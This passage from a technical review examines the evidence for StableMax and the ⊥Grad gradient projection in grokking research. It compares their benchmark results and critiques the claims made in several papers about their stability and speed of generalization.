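These gaps are small. Each figure averages three to five runs, and results for both StableMax and ordinary cross-entropy typically varied by several percentage points from run to run. The comparison gives a fairly good reason to prefer the repair, but little evidence that StableMax performs differently from ordinary cross-entropy.

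Rounding doesn't seem to have limited StableMax's accuracy, because computing StableMax in float64 gave about the same result (95.6 to 97.4%). Its logits were large, however, with final float32 margins between 3,200 and 6,313, compared with 18 to 37 for the repaired loss. Barron and colleagues attribute this to StableMax's linear growth. With softmax, a modest margin makes the gradient small enough for weight decay to balance, while StableMax's logits have to grow much further before that happens.

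They also tested the remedy that Liu and colleagues had used to remove slingshots, which subtracts the mean from the logit gradients. It reached 97.9% at the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ but fell below 50% at the two smaller values. With 31 classes, subtracting the mean restores only 1/31 of the missing gradient on the correct logit.

All of these runs used weight decay, whereas Prieto and colleagues designed StableMax to show what happens without it. The repair has also had some success without weight decay. It avoided the spike in the a² + b² runs described earlier. On a³ + b, a similar spike took the standard loss from 60% to 21%. Neither comparison includes StableMax.

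Because the repair changes only the rounding, these runs are better evidence that collapse harms generalization than the StableMax runs are. But they cover an easier case. The standard network had already reached about 60% on both tasks before the spike, so it was well on its way to generalizing. In the 40% setting modulo 113, the network is still at chance when collapse begins. Running the repaired loss in that setting without weight decay would test whether rounding was the obstacle. If the network doesn't grok, StableMax must succeed there partly because it is a different loss.

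### The cost on ordinary tasks

Prieto and colleagues also tried StableMax on standard benchmarks. For images, they trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, for 100 epochs with SGD and a small weight decay. For text, they trained GPT-2 Small for one epoch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using AdamW and a weight decay of 0.01. In each case they changed only the softmax in the loss. They scored the text model by how often the correct token was among its top five predictions.

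| Task | Softmax | StableMax |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 image classes) | 87.17% | 87.01% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 image classes) | 59.98% | 60.63% |
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 image classes) | 69.33% | 65.87% |
| WikiText-103 (top five) | 60.48% | 51.85% |

StableMax and softmax perform about equally on CIFAR, given differences of 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs. StableMax is clearly worse on ImageNet and WikiText. Replacing the softmax in GPT-2's attention layers, rather than the one in the loss, hurt performance less, with a score of 58.52%.

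The number of classes probably explains much of this. Suppose the correct logit is a and all the others are −a. To give the correct class a probability of one half among 10 classes, a must be 1.1 with softmax and 2 with StableMax. With 50,000 classes, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, a must be 5.4 with softmax and about 223 with StableMax. Under StableMax, each wrong class keeps a small probability, and these add up across tens of thousands of classes.

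StableMax is also less useful on these tasks because, as Barron and colleagues note, such extreme margins are uncommon in large-scale training. They do occur sometimes. The language model trained by Liu and colleagues had a loss of exactly zero on about 3% of its tokens, but the exact repair handles those tokens without changing the loss on the rest.

### Puzzle-solving networks

StableMax is nevertheless also used outside grokking research, in small networks that solve puzzles by applying the same layers repeatedly. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a 27-million-parameter network that learns difficult Sudokus from only 1,000 training puzzles. Its loss uses StableMax in these small-data experiments "to improve generalization performance". *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reduced the design to a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model, and kept StableMax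 "for improved stability". The smaller model solved 87.4% of the difficult Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for the earlier one.

StableMax can't explain that improvement, since both models used it. It's also unclear how much it helped either model, because Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the effect of seven other design choices but not of the loss. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained the Tiny Recursive Model with weight decay, at a strength of 1.0 for Sudoku, which is far from the unregularized setting StableMax was meant for. Still, StableMax makes some sense here because the training set is small enough to memorize, and its weakness with many classes hardly matters when a Sudoku cell has only nine possible digits.

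Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, tried to combine StableMax's stability with softmax's accuracy. For positive logits, their StableMax3 uses the Taylor series of the exponential up to x³, and StableMax5 goes up to x⁵. For a negative logit, both use the reciprocal of the value for the positive logit of the same size, as StableMax does. Adding terms to the series brings the function closer to softmax but makes it collapse sooner. The thresholds below are approximate because software can sum the terms in different orders.

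| Function | Loss on [9, −9, −9] | Value of a at which [a, −a, −a] collapses in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| StableMax | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 5,800 |
| StableMax3 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 |
| StableMax5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 |
| Softmax | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.7 |

In an early version of Es'kin and Smorkalov's puzzle solver, switching from StableMax to StableMax3 raised Sudoku accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3%. In a stronger version, StableMax scored 89.9% and both variants scored 90.5%. Es'kin and Smorkalov don't report the spread between runs, and results on this benchmark can change a good deal with the training setup. When they retrained the Tiny Recursive Model on more limited hardware, it scored 79.1% instead of 87.4%. The 0.6-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the variants are better, and without a softmax run for comparison, we can't tell whether these models need StableMax at all.

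## How does ⊥Grad work, and how strong is the evidence for it?

Prieto and colleagues designed ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad") to stop a network from scaling up its logits, which StableMax doesn't do. Before each optimizer step, ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that lies along the current weights.

With weights θ, gradient g and learning rate η, Prieto and colleagues define the update as

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

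θ_new = θ − η g⊥

The dot product θ·g multiplies matching entries and adds them up. For a network with only two weights, (3, 4), and a gradient of (−2, −1), θ·g is −10 and θ·θ is 25, so the fraction is −0.4. Subtracting −0.4 × (3, 4) from the gradient leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two methods give:

| Update | New weights | Length of the weight vector (5 before the step) |
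|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | (3.2, 4.1) | 5.201 |
| ⊥Grad | (3.08, 3.94) | 5.001 |

The weight vector still gets slightly longer under ⊥Grad. By Pythagoras, each step adds η²‖g⊥‖² to its squared length, which is very little when the learning rate η is small.

### Why the step still lowers the loss

The gradient is the sum of g⊥ and the part that ⊥Grad removes. Those two are at right angles, so g·g⊥ = ‖g⊥‖². A small step of −ηg⊥ therefore changes the loss by about

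−η (g·g⊥) = −η‖g⊥‖²

with an error proportional to η². Unless g⊥ is zero, this change is negative, and for a small enough learning rate it outweighs the error. In the example, the loss falls by about 0.1, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary gradient descent. The other 0.4 would have come from lengthening the weights.

Prieto and colleagues overstate ⊥Grad's effect when they say it prevents naive loss minimization "altogether", because a network can scale its logits by rotating its weight vectors as well as by lengthening them. Suppose one logit is always 0, and the network computes the other from a positive input x through two hidden units. If the input weights are (1, 0) and the output weights are (0.6, 0.8), the logit is 0.6x. Rotating the input weights to (0.6, 0.8) raises it to x without lengthening either vector. This multiplies every logit by the same factor, and ⊥Grad permits it.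 It is a less serious problem than growing weights because the scaling stops once the two vectors line up.

The proof also doesn't cover Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. On its first step, Adam turns (−0.8, 0.6) into roughly (−1, 1), and the weights move to (3.1, 3.9). That step isn't at right angles to the weights, and it shortens them to 4.98. Later steps also use averages of past gradients, which were at right angles to the weights at the time, not to the current weights. ⊥AdamW, the version of ⊥Grad built on AdamW, projects only the gradient, so its steps aren't guaranteed to be at right angles to the weights or to lower the loss. *Decoupled Orthogonal Dynamics* (Chen, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) therefore applies the projection a second time, after Adam's rescaling.

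The projection predates ⊥Grad. *Training nGPT* (2026) describes it as an established operation for weights whose scale doesn't matter, and traces it to work by Cho and Lee in 2017. *AdamP* (2020) applies it to the momentum update, but only for weights that feed into a normalization layer. Scaling up these weights doesn't change the network's outputs, but makes later steps relatively smaller. AdamP identifies them by checking whether the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the weights, so it doesn't alter the strongly aligned gradients that ⊥Grad was designed to change.

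### How fast do networks generalize with ⊥Grad?

Prieto and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 113, without weight decay. With ⊥SGD, the SGD version of ⊥Grad, the network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. It had no initial phase of overfitting, so strictly speaking it didn't grok. The network also generalized without that phase when trained with ⊥AdamW.

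On addition modulo 113, Birdal and co-authors compared ⊥Grad with AdamW at a range of weight decay strengths. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay before generalization up to a point, but at a strength of 8 the network no longer generalized fully. With ⊥Grad, the network generalized sooner than with the best of these settings, and its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time. The comparison would be more convincing if they had also varied the learning rate, since it affects both methods.

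They also plotted the paths of three networks across a two-dimensional slice of the loss surface. The networks trained with plain SGD and with SGD plus weight decay first moved in the same direction, which lowered the training loss but raised the test loss. The one with weight decay later turned toward a region where both losses were low. The network trained with ⊥SGD moved toward such a region from the start, although SGD with weight decay eventually reached a lower loss.

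These results are good evidence that restraining the weights from the start can remove the delay. Truong found that a network can still be slow to generalize when a clamp holds its weight norm fixed. The two findings are compatible because Truong applied the clamp only after the network had memorized its data, while ⊥Grad acts from the first step.

Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026) independently support the general idea in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*. They penalized hidden activations whose length strayed from a fixed target, rather than changing the optimizer. On arithmetic modulo 97, a plain network generalized after 2,460 epochs with the penalty and 15,540 with a weight decay of 0.1. A transformer gained much less, from 8,000 epochs to 5,200. The sixfold speedup probably overstates the penalty's advantage, because the only other weight decay they list for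 the plain network is 0.001. Prieto and colleagues tried values up to 8, and the delay before generalization shrank as weight decay rose over much of that range.

The time a network takes to reach a given accuracy can also be a misleading measure. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, studied Muon, an optimizer that makes each update matrix approximately orthogonal. (This is a different operation from making the update orthogonal to the weights.) On addition modulo 97, Wang compared standard Muon with a cheaper version that orthogonalizes less precisely:

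| Optimizer | First reaches 95% test accuracy | Stays at 95% or above from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Muon | step 1,750 | step 1,750 |
| Cheaper version | step 1,395 | step 3,800 |

The version of Muon that uses less compute generalized sooner but was much less stable. In six of eight runs, its accuracy collapsed after it first generalized, to as low as 23%. Even standard Muon isn't always stable. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), a network that had already generalized fell to 29% accuracy during a run of 100,000 steps before finishing at 96%. The 400 iterations for ⊥SGD are the time it took to first generalize, so they don't measure how well the solution lasts.

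### Projection or larger steps?

There is a further complication, because the released code does something that the published update rule leaves out. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, points out that after projecting the gradient, Prieto and colleagues' implementation stretches it back to its original length:

ĝ = (‖g‖ / (‖g⊥‖ + ε)) g⊥

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The software library pytorch-optimizer includes a version of ⊥Grad that does the same, separately for each weight matrix or bias vector.

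In the two-weight example, this stretches (−0.8, 0.6) to about (−1.79, 1.34), making the step 2.24 times as long. In general, if s is the cosine similarity between the gradient and the weights, the factor is 1/√(1 − s²). Prieto and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.9 in output layers trained in the ordinary way, which gives a factor of 2.3. A similarity of 0.99 gives 7.1. The useful part of the gradient therefore gets a higher learning rate when naive loss minimization would otherwise dominate.

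This matters for ⊥SGD because, starting from the same weights, plain SGD and ⊥SGD without stretching move equally far at right angles to the weights. Projection alone can help only by keeping the weights small, which keeps the gradients from fading, and stretching adds a second advantage.

⊥AdamW doesn't settle the question. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so stretching the gradient makes little difference to Adam's steps. For the same reason, the steps stay about as long after projection as before. Nearly all of that length now goes into the useful part, so ⊥AdamW would take larger useful steps even without the stretching.

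But larger steps are probably not the whole explanation, because collapse still stopped grokking in the earlier SGD experiments, where a rescaled learning rate kept the steps from shrinking. So projection probably matters for whether a network generalizes, while the stretching may account for some of the speed. Running ⊥SGD on modular arithmetic with and without the stretching would show how much.

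Hedges compared the two versions over ten seeds on CIFAR-10 images and found no statistically significant difference. I think this is weak evidence about grokking, because Hedges used ResNet18. In a standard ResNet18, a normalization layer follows each convolution, so rescaling the convolution's weights leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient therefore has almost no component along those weights, so ⊥Grad removes little and the stretching factor stays close to 1.

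Stretching can also magnify rounding errors. If a bias vector has only one entry, its gradient always lies along it, so the projection should leave exactly zero. In float32 it may leave a tiny error, and the constant in pytorch-optimizer's code, 10⁻³⁰, is too small to stop the code from stretching that error to the full size of the gradient. Leaving biases out of the projection avoids this.

### Where does ⊥Grad stop?

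Without stretching, ⊥Grad stops when g⊥ is zero, which means that the gradient is either zero or parallel to the weights. Hedges shows that g⊥ shrinks to zero under gradient descent with this rule if the learning rate is small enough. Hedges also claims that the weights converge to a point where ⊥Grad stops, but the proof has a gap. It infers convergence from the fact that the squared lengths of all the steps have a finite sum. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also meet that condition, yet they can carry the weights indefinitely far along a path.

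By the same argument, the weights can grow only a limited amount. The sum of the squared step lengths is less than 2η times the initial loss, and so is the total increase in the squared weight norm. A network that guesses among 113 classes starts with a loss of about 4.7. If a learning rate of 0.1 is small enough for the theorem to apply, the squared norm grows by less than 1, however long training lasts.

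⊥Grad's stopping points are also closely linked to weight decay. Once a homogeneous network has fitted its training data, enlarging its weights lowers the loss, so the gradient at a stopping point must be −λθ for some positive λ. SGD with a weight decay of λ stops under exactly the same condition. (If ⊥Grad treats each layer separately, λ can differ between layers.) So although ⊥Grad adds no penalty to the loss, it still limits the weight norm and can stop at the same solutions as training with suitable weight decay.

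This analysis doesn't guarantee that a stopping point generalizes. A zero g⊥ shows only that the loss is flat in the remaining directions. That is also true at a saddle point, so a stopping point may not be the local minimum "with respect to the decision boundary" that Hedges calls it.

Hedges shows that the stretched version, by contrast, can converge only by landing exactly on a point where the gradient is parallel to the weights or by approaching one where the gradient vanishes. The gradient can't vanish at finite weights in a homogeneous network that has fitted its data perfectly, because scaling up the weights would still lower the loss. So the stretched version should keep moving unless it happens to land exactly on a point of the first kind. This is another reason to check whether networks trained with ⊥Grad keep their test accuracy over long runs.

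### Results on ordinary tasks

Prieto and colleagues also tried ⊥Grad in the ResNet18 and GPT-2 setups they used for StableMax. The ranges below are standard deviations over five seeds for CIFAR and three for the other tasks.

| Task | Baseline | ⊥Grad |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.17 ± 0.2% | 87.22 ± 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.98 ± 0.4% | 62.69 ± 0.1% |
| ImageNet-1k | 69.33 ± 0.04% | 68.95 ± 0.03% |
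| WikiText-103 (top five) | 60.48 ± 0.04% | 59.64 ± 0.04% |

⊥Grad lowers accuracy much less than StableMax does on the two larger tasks, though the drops of 0.4 and 0.8 points are well outside the spread between runs. Similarly, in *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (2026), a run that removed the part of each update along the weights but kept weight decay finished with a higher validation loss than AdamW at the same peak learning rate.

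The gain of 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 is the only clear improvement, and it may disappear with better training. Chen and colleagues reached 74.5% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18 and plain Adam, although they trained for three times as many epochs and used extra techniques such as label smoothing.

If ⊥Grad restrains confidence, it should also improve calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Hedges trained ResNet18 on 10% of CIFAR-10 with 20 different seeds. Accuracy was nearly the same with SGD (75.2%) and ⊥Grad (75.3%), but test loss was lower with ⊥Grad, at 1.19 rather than 1.26. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.161 rather than 0.168, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing a suitable temperature after training is much simpler and cut calibration error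 to 0.015 for both optimizers, so ⊥Grad is not a substitute for it.

The final weight norms were also almost identical (79.69 for SGD and 79.72 for ⊥Grad), so ⊥Grad didn't lower the test loss by keeping the overall weight norm down. The effects were larger in a wider network, where ⊥Grad reduced the test loss from 1.05 to 0.88 and the average largest logit from 12.1 to 8.7 over five seeds. In a single run of 1,000 epochs, ⊥Grad did worse on clean images (65.8% against 70.5%) but slightly better on average on corrupted ones.

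### Can it stop a network from memorizing wrong labels?

Mai (2026) tested this in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* by training networks on MNIST digits, using Adam with and without the projection. With 500 training images, 30% of them mislabelled, the projection raised a small convolutional network's test accuracy from 52.2% to 69.0%. Training accuracy fell from 96.8% to 71.2%, close to the 70% of labels that were correct, which suggests that the network fitted far fewer of the wrong ones. A plain network's test accuracy rose from 64.0% to 67.7%.

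The effect weakened with 48,000 images. Mai found that with this larger set, the gradients were already nearly at right angles to the weights, so the projection removed little. The networks trained with it also ended with larger weight norms. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images and 20% of the labels wrong, ResNet18 eventually memorized the wrong labels with or without the projection. ⊥Grad seems to help most when the training set is small and easy to memorize, as it is in grokking tasks. However, Mai didn't systematically compare it with weight decay or early stopping, either of which might produce similar gains on the small MNIST set.

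Chen and colleagues' optimizer, AdamO, keeps the movement along the weights but controls it separately. It uses Adam for changes in direction and a simpler rule, with its own learning rate and weight decay, for changes in length. On CIFAR-100, they compared it with other optimizers and with versions of AdamO that lacked one component:

| Optimizer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AdamW | 74.75% |
| AdamP | 75.07% |
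| AdamO with ordinary weight decay | 74.82% |
| AdamO without its special projection for normalized layers | 76.17% |
| AdamO without adaptive steps for length | 75.21% |
| Full AdamO | 79.74% |

They conclude that projection alone achieves little and that weight decay must act only on the length of the weights. The first conclusion fits the small gain from AdamP. The second is doubtful, because AdamW's weight decay also multiplies every weight by the same factor, which changes only the length of the weights. By their own formulas, the two kinds of decay can differ only in strength and timing. AdamO ties its decay to the learning rate for length, which starts at about six times the learning rate for direction, so part of the five-point gap may come from different amounts of weight decay.

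AdamO didn't speed up grokking either. On addition modulo 97, with a weight decay of 1.0, it first passed 95% test accuracy at epoch 2,785, compared with 2,508 for AdamW and 2,425 for AdamP. Chen and colleagues don't report how much these times varied between runs. The result doesn't contradict those for ⊥Grad, since AdamO still lets the gradient lengthen the weights, but it suggests that separating length from direction isn't enough to remove the delay if the weights can still grow.
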